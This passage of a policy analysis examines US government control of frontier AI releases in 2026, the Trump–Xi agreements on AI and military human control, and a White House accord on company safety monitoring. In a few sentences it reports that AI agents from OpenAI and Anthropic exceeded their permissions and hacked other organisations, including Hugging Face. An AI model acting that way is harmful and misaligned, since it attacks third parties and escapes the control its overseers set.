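On 26 June, the day Lutnick first eased the restrictions on Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls the partners government-approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it to users. On 8 July the administration reportedly approved a broad launch.

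OpenAI received no public order and faced no formal penalty. It may have complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, as the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues. OpenAI also said it was helping the administration develop a repeatable process for later releases, which gave it another reason to comply, because a company that helps write the rules can expect to find them easier to follow. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

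The agencies met their August deadline for the voluntary framework, but the White House refused to disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still secret in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing those models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*).

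The second question affects whether other countries could check an American promise. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. If the framework rules out such access, an ally would lose its independent view of American models, and Chinese inspectors would have no chance of getting one. Secrecy also weakens a promise because Beijing cannot rely on a rule it is not allowed to read.

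### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, says the administration now decides which standards a frontier model must meet, who may use it early and when it can be released to the public, all without a statute. Such a power invites favouritism, because an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart without disclosing it. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to consider a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

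Replying for the administration, Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He expected more rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the path in the June executive order.

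That answer nearly concedes the critics' point, because a framework that companies join under threat is not voluntary in the ordinary sense. The framework still differs from a licence in one way that matters to another government. A licensing law would make a company wait for officials' approval before releasing a model, but in the United States in 2026 a company may release one without approval and risk receiving a letter.

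Congress has begun to consider a more explicit power. The Center for American Progress describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the problem. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports a bipartisan proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike export controls, such a law could cover systems that have no foreign users, and it would give judges a text to apply. How much it would help a leader keep a promise about training depends on whether its definition of a system includes unfinished models.

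### How far the June order supports a promise

The episode counts against a simple version of the dispersal argument. One cabinet secretary signed a letter, and within hours a private company withdrew a product it had offered to hundreds of millions of people, an effect similar to that of a permissive action link.

However, taking a service offline is about the easiest thing to demand of an AI company. Lutnick did not tell Anthropic to stop training models or to bar its American employees from using Mythos and Fable internally. Foreign employees did lose access, which is the closest the order came to affecting research. Rozenshtein warned that a lasting restriction of that kind could make it hard for American laboratories to recruit and could keep out the people who fix safety problems. A president could slow a laboratory down this way, but the restriction would most hurt the firms with the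 most foreign researchers.

The order would have achieved nothing if Anthropic had already published the weights, and the export regulations exempt widely available software anyway.

The outcome would be less certain if a president needed to stop every leading developer at once. The government could send six letters almost as quickly as one, and OpenAI's behaviour suggests that some companies would stop without one. But companies would have more reason to resist a long halt than an eighteen-day one, and they have the money to hire good lawyers. Public pressure would also grow. Within two days of the June order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from major firms such as Nvidia, had signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift it. Rozenshtein thought the government itself wanted a quick end because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry.

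A promise to China would also be odd to defend under export law. Lutnick justified his order by the danger that Chinese military intelligence, among others, would use the models. If Trump used the same powers to keep a promise to Xi to hold back a model, his lawyers would have to tell a judge that the pause was a measure against China. Xi might also gain little from the pause if he feared what Americans could do with the model, because the rule would only keep foreigners from using it.

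A company that obeys the president must also be able to control its own systems. After their AI agents exceeded their permissions and attacked other organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work without being ordered to by any official. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its tests and riskier training. The incidents show that a promise could fail even if the president and the company both mean to keep it, a risk that Khrushchev also ran with his officers in Cuba. In a White House accord that September, companies promised controls against such behaviour, among other things.

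## AI commitments at the summits of September to December 2026

President Trump and President Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Washington and Shenzhen meetings produced agreements about AI. On 29 September, between those two meetings, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with executives of six American companies. Neither leader promised in any of these agreements to limit what a company trains or releases.

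### A dialogue and an incident channel

Trump ruled out a larger agreement on AI before he met Xi in Washington. Lawmakers and AI executives had urged him to seek a safety framework at the summit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). He wrote on social media that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, referring to the Department of Justice, which generally acts only after someone has broken a law. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control".

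Officials had meanwhile prepared a smaller measure. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes exchanges on AI during trade consultations just before the summit. On 21 September Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other.

The White House published the outcome late on 25 September. Its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", but researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. Both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according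 to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Some people likened the channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. Unlike the governments connected by the 1963 hotline, which owned all the weapons in question, the US and Chinese governments may know less about an AI incident than the company involved. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies' systems. Trump could warn Beijing about a similar incident only after a developer had noticed it and told someone in government, and no general federal law requires developers to report such incidents. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend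 on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The speech came fifty days after he announced the American proposal. The 1963 hotline took 261 days from proposal to opening, so the delay is not yet a sign of failure.

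It is less clear whether the dialogue met on time. The Korea Times read the November deadline as referring to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen talks would advance the dialogue, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). If the leaders' meeting was the promised exchange, it was brief, since they talked for about an hour and also had to cover trade, Iran and Taiwan.

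Military talks have moved further. US and Chinese defence officials held a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the two governments plan to complete a memorandum on the subject, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The Pentagon gave no details of what the officials had agreed.

### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

The most concrete promise of the autumn concerns military AI, and the public knows of it mainly from a television interview. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" made with AI. He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions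 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, contains all three versions.

Bessent's versions of the promise differ in what they would allow. Some warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a sailor approving each shot. If humans must take part in every military decision, using those guns might break the promise. If the promise covers only the start of a major operation, an officer could order an offensive and let software choose every target in it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders more room than Bessent's broadest version.

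Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted in late November that neither side had explained how the promise would work. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports the idea but thinks that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A human would still be involved, but might do little more than press the button. Liao added that China's armed forces want AI precisely because it speeds up their decisions.

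### What each government put in writing

The Chinese government's account of Shenzhen does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, and the wording is close to what he had used in Washington. The American government had published no readout by 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and VOA found no written statement from the talks that included the military promise.

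The two men may have agreed on it, and Beijing may have preferred not to advertise a limit on its own forces. Or Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into something more specific. In September the White House said both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's English account of Shenzhen still used "artificial intelligence", a smaller discrepancy that gives some reason for caution.

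Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, adopted a four-point written declaration on the same day, so lack of time to draft a text doesn't explain the omission. The declaration covered strategic stability, international security, supplies of oil products and reform of the United Nations, according to Realitatea's Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

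The promise that President Biden and Xi made in Lima on 16 November 2024 was narrower and firmer. Both governments' written summaries of that meeting recorded that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent reported the Shenzhen promise correctly, it includes the Lima one and goes much further, since a nuclear strike is only one kind of major military action. But a diplomat who accused China of breaking the Shenzhen promise would have to quote Bessent rather than China's own words, which are available for the Lima promise.

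The agreement on "minimum guardrails" that press reports also mentioned goes back to Trump himself. After Shenzhen he told NBC that he and Xi both thought some safeguards, at least minimal ones, would be good. Asked what they would be, he said the two of them had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea, citing Reuters. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" at a White House press conference and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Without a definition, officials in either country have nothing to carry out, and nobody can show that either leader has broken the agreement.

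### The White House accord

Trump's agreement with American companies is more detailed than anything he agreed with Xi, although it fills only one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- **Monitoring.** It will track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not hack into systems in unintended ways.
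- **An internal team.** Staff will check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body will assess the same things.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors will oversee the controls and receive the reports.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times lists others who came to the White House but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD. Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to other developers, so they could make the accord much more effective by cutting off any company that broke it. Nvidia, which is also a supplier, signed the accord but did not promise to do this.

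The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and includes no penalties. It does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard. Each company could therefore choose an auditor it finds agreeable. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and according to the text, it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote as if it had settled the matter, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

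A more basic limitation for a bargain with China is that China is not a party to the accord. The companies made their promise to Trump and the public. If Meta dismissed its auditor, Xi would have no agreement to invoke, and Trump would not have broken his word to anyone. The auditors report to the companies' own directors, and nothing in the four layers gives the American government, let alone a foreign one, a right to see those reports. By contrast, Soviet inspectors worked outside a private plant in Utah because the American government had promised in the INF Treaty to admit them.

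The accord could still help a later agreement. Companies that already log what happens during training and let outsiders check the logs would find it easier to prove to a foreign inspector that they had stopped training. But they have promised only to monitor their models, and could comply fully with the accord while training as fast as they liked.

### Who has to carry out each promise

The table sorts these commitments by whether a leader can directly order the people who must keep them.

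| Commitment | Who must carry it out | Does the leader command them? | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control nuclear use (Biden and Xi, 2024) | Each country's armed forces | Yes | In both written summaries; unclear whether either side has acted on it |
| Humans involved in major military actions (Trump and Xi) | Each country's armed forces | Yes | Known from Bessent's account |
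| AI dialogue | Officials | Yes | Begun, according to Bessent |
| AI incident channel | Officials, and companies that detect incidents | Officials yes; American companies no | Still being set up on 10 November |
| Exchange of testing methods | Officials, and companies that own the models | Officials yes; American companies no | Expected, according to Bessent |
| Minimum guardrails | Nobody has defined this | Unknown | No content published |
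| White House accord | Six companies | No | Signed, voluntary |

On its face, this fits the idea that leaders make promises about what they command. Trump and Xi made their clearest promise about soldiers, who have to obey them. Trump left commercial AI to the companies, on terms that Basu summed up as "police yourselves".

However, the promises in the first three rows also required the leaders to give up very little. American policy already reserved the decision on nuclear use for humans, and holding a dialogue involves no concession. If leaders had only wanted to make the easiest promises, the table would look nearly the same, so it can't show on its own that command was the reason.

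### Power or will

Trump commands the armed forces and could order strict limits on autonomous weapons. But on 30 September, seven weeks before Shenzhen, his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. The plan doesn't contradict the promise, because a human can approve what drones do, but it suggests that Trump's complete authority over the forces has not made him eager to restrict them.

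Trump does not command private companies, but his government has imposed binding rules on them when it wanted to. In June, its order took two of Anthropic's models offline. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. In January, House members had evidently doubted that the department had any power over remote access. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the new rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

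Lack of will therefore explains the absence of limits on commercial AI better than lack of power does. Trump made clear before the September summit that he did not intend to negotiate limits on AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, on the day he met Xi, he told leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran (2026).

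Xi's conduct also suggests that limited power over developers was not the main obstacle. If it were, Xi should have been able to offer more than Trump did, because he has far more power over Chinese developers than Trump has over American ones. But neither government has reported any Chinese offer to hold back a model. In July Xi had encouraged other countries to use open-source AI, which would be difficult to combine with tight limits on publishing models.

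But the will and the power to commit are hard to separate completely, because a leader may not want a bargain that he expects the other side to break. Trump told CBS in November, "I don't mind guardrails", but said he would not accept rules that left the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He also claimed that China had no guardrails (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*). This is wrong about chatbots for the Chinese public, which need the internet regulator's acceptance, but closer to the truth about training. If Xi could prove that Chinese companies had stopped training, Trump's stated objection would lose most of its force. His reluctance may therefore partly reflect doubt about what Xi can deliver, which is an instance of Fearon's commitment problem.

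The rules of June and November controlled who could use models and chips. No president has yet tried the hardest kind of order, which would make every leading American laboratory stop training, so nobody knows how far his power extends.

### Developers who asked to slow down

Several leaders of AI companies had asked for a slowdown, so Trump could not easily blame the companies for refusing one. In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk supported him, and the developers' appeals reached Trump before Xi arrived in Washington. But in a phone call that month to Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, Trump called the idea of an AI takeover "a hoax", according to Financial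 Express.

These calls are some evidence that a president could get companies' consent, but a company gives up nothing by calling for a coordinated slowdown until somebody coordinates one. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more independent. Basu also reports that Anthropic, in a leaked share prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Both companies could still sincerely prefer a slowdown that binds everyone. To slow down together, they would also need antitrust protection of the kind the Defense Production Act can provide.

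Pressure for a rule may now come from Congress. The Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and Trump told CBS he was ready to work with them on safeguards. Some of them want much more than he does. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humans might lose control of superintelligent systems. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted it and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Trump could veto such a law, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

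### "As long as you and I are in charge"

Trump opened the Shenzhen meeting by telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". The Straits Times noted that Trump has two years left in office. Xi, who is 73, faces no term limit.

Trump also said in 2025 that Xi had promised not to attack Taiwan while Trump was president. *Trump again claims Xi told him China won't act on Taiwan* reports that Beijing publicly denied his first account of this and that he later repeated the claim. If the assurance exists, it expires with his presidency. The military AI promise has no stated end date, but for both promises the public depends on one side's account of a conversation.

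An arrangement can fail even if the other country's leader stays the same. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Xi was in charge throughout. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore the channel, but have used it little since, according to UA.News. An incident channel for AI could also be suspended or go unused, perhaps during a crisis in which it was needed.

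The Biden administration's AI talks were also short-lived. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not meet again before Biden left office, so Bessent has now had to announce a "new dialogue".

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Huang, who signed the accord, resigned from Nvidia in November during a scandal over his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. The accord commits the companies as well as their executives, so his successor inherits the promise but is not obliged to keep it.

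Research on alliances suggests that democracies keep their promises fairly well when leaders change, but it covers written agreements between states, and most of what Trump and Xi agreed about AI is less formal. A completed memorandum on crisis communication would give officials a text to work from after both leaders have left office. A statute would bind the United States more firmly. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills intended to preserve human accountability and judgement in the armed forces' use of AI, but Congress has passed neither. Either bill, if it became law, could make part of the Shenzhen promise a legal duty for Trump's successor. No comparable law would bind Xi, who could abandon his commitments without telling anyone.

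Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could put in writing there what Bessent described, but they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. China has threatened countermeasures over the November chip rules, so the two governments may spend the weeks before Miami arguing about computing power rather than how each will use it.
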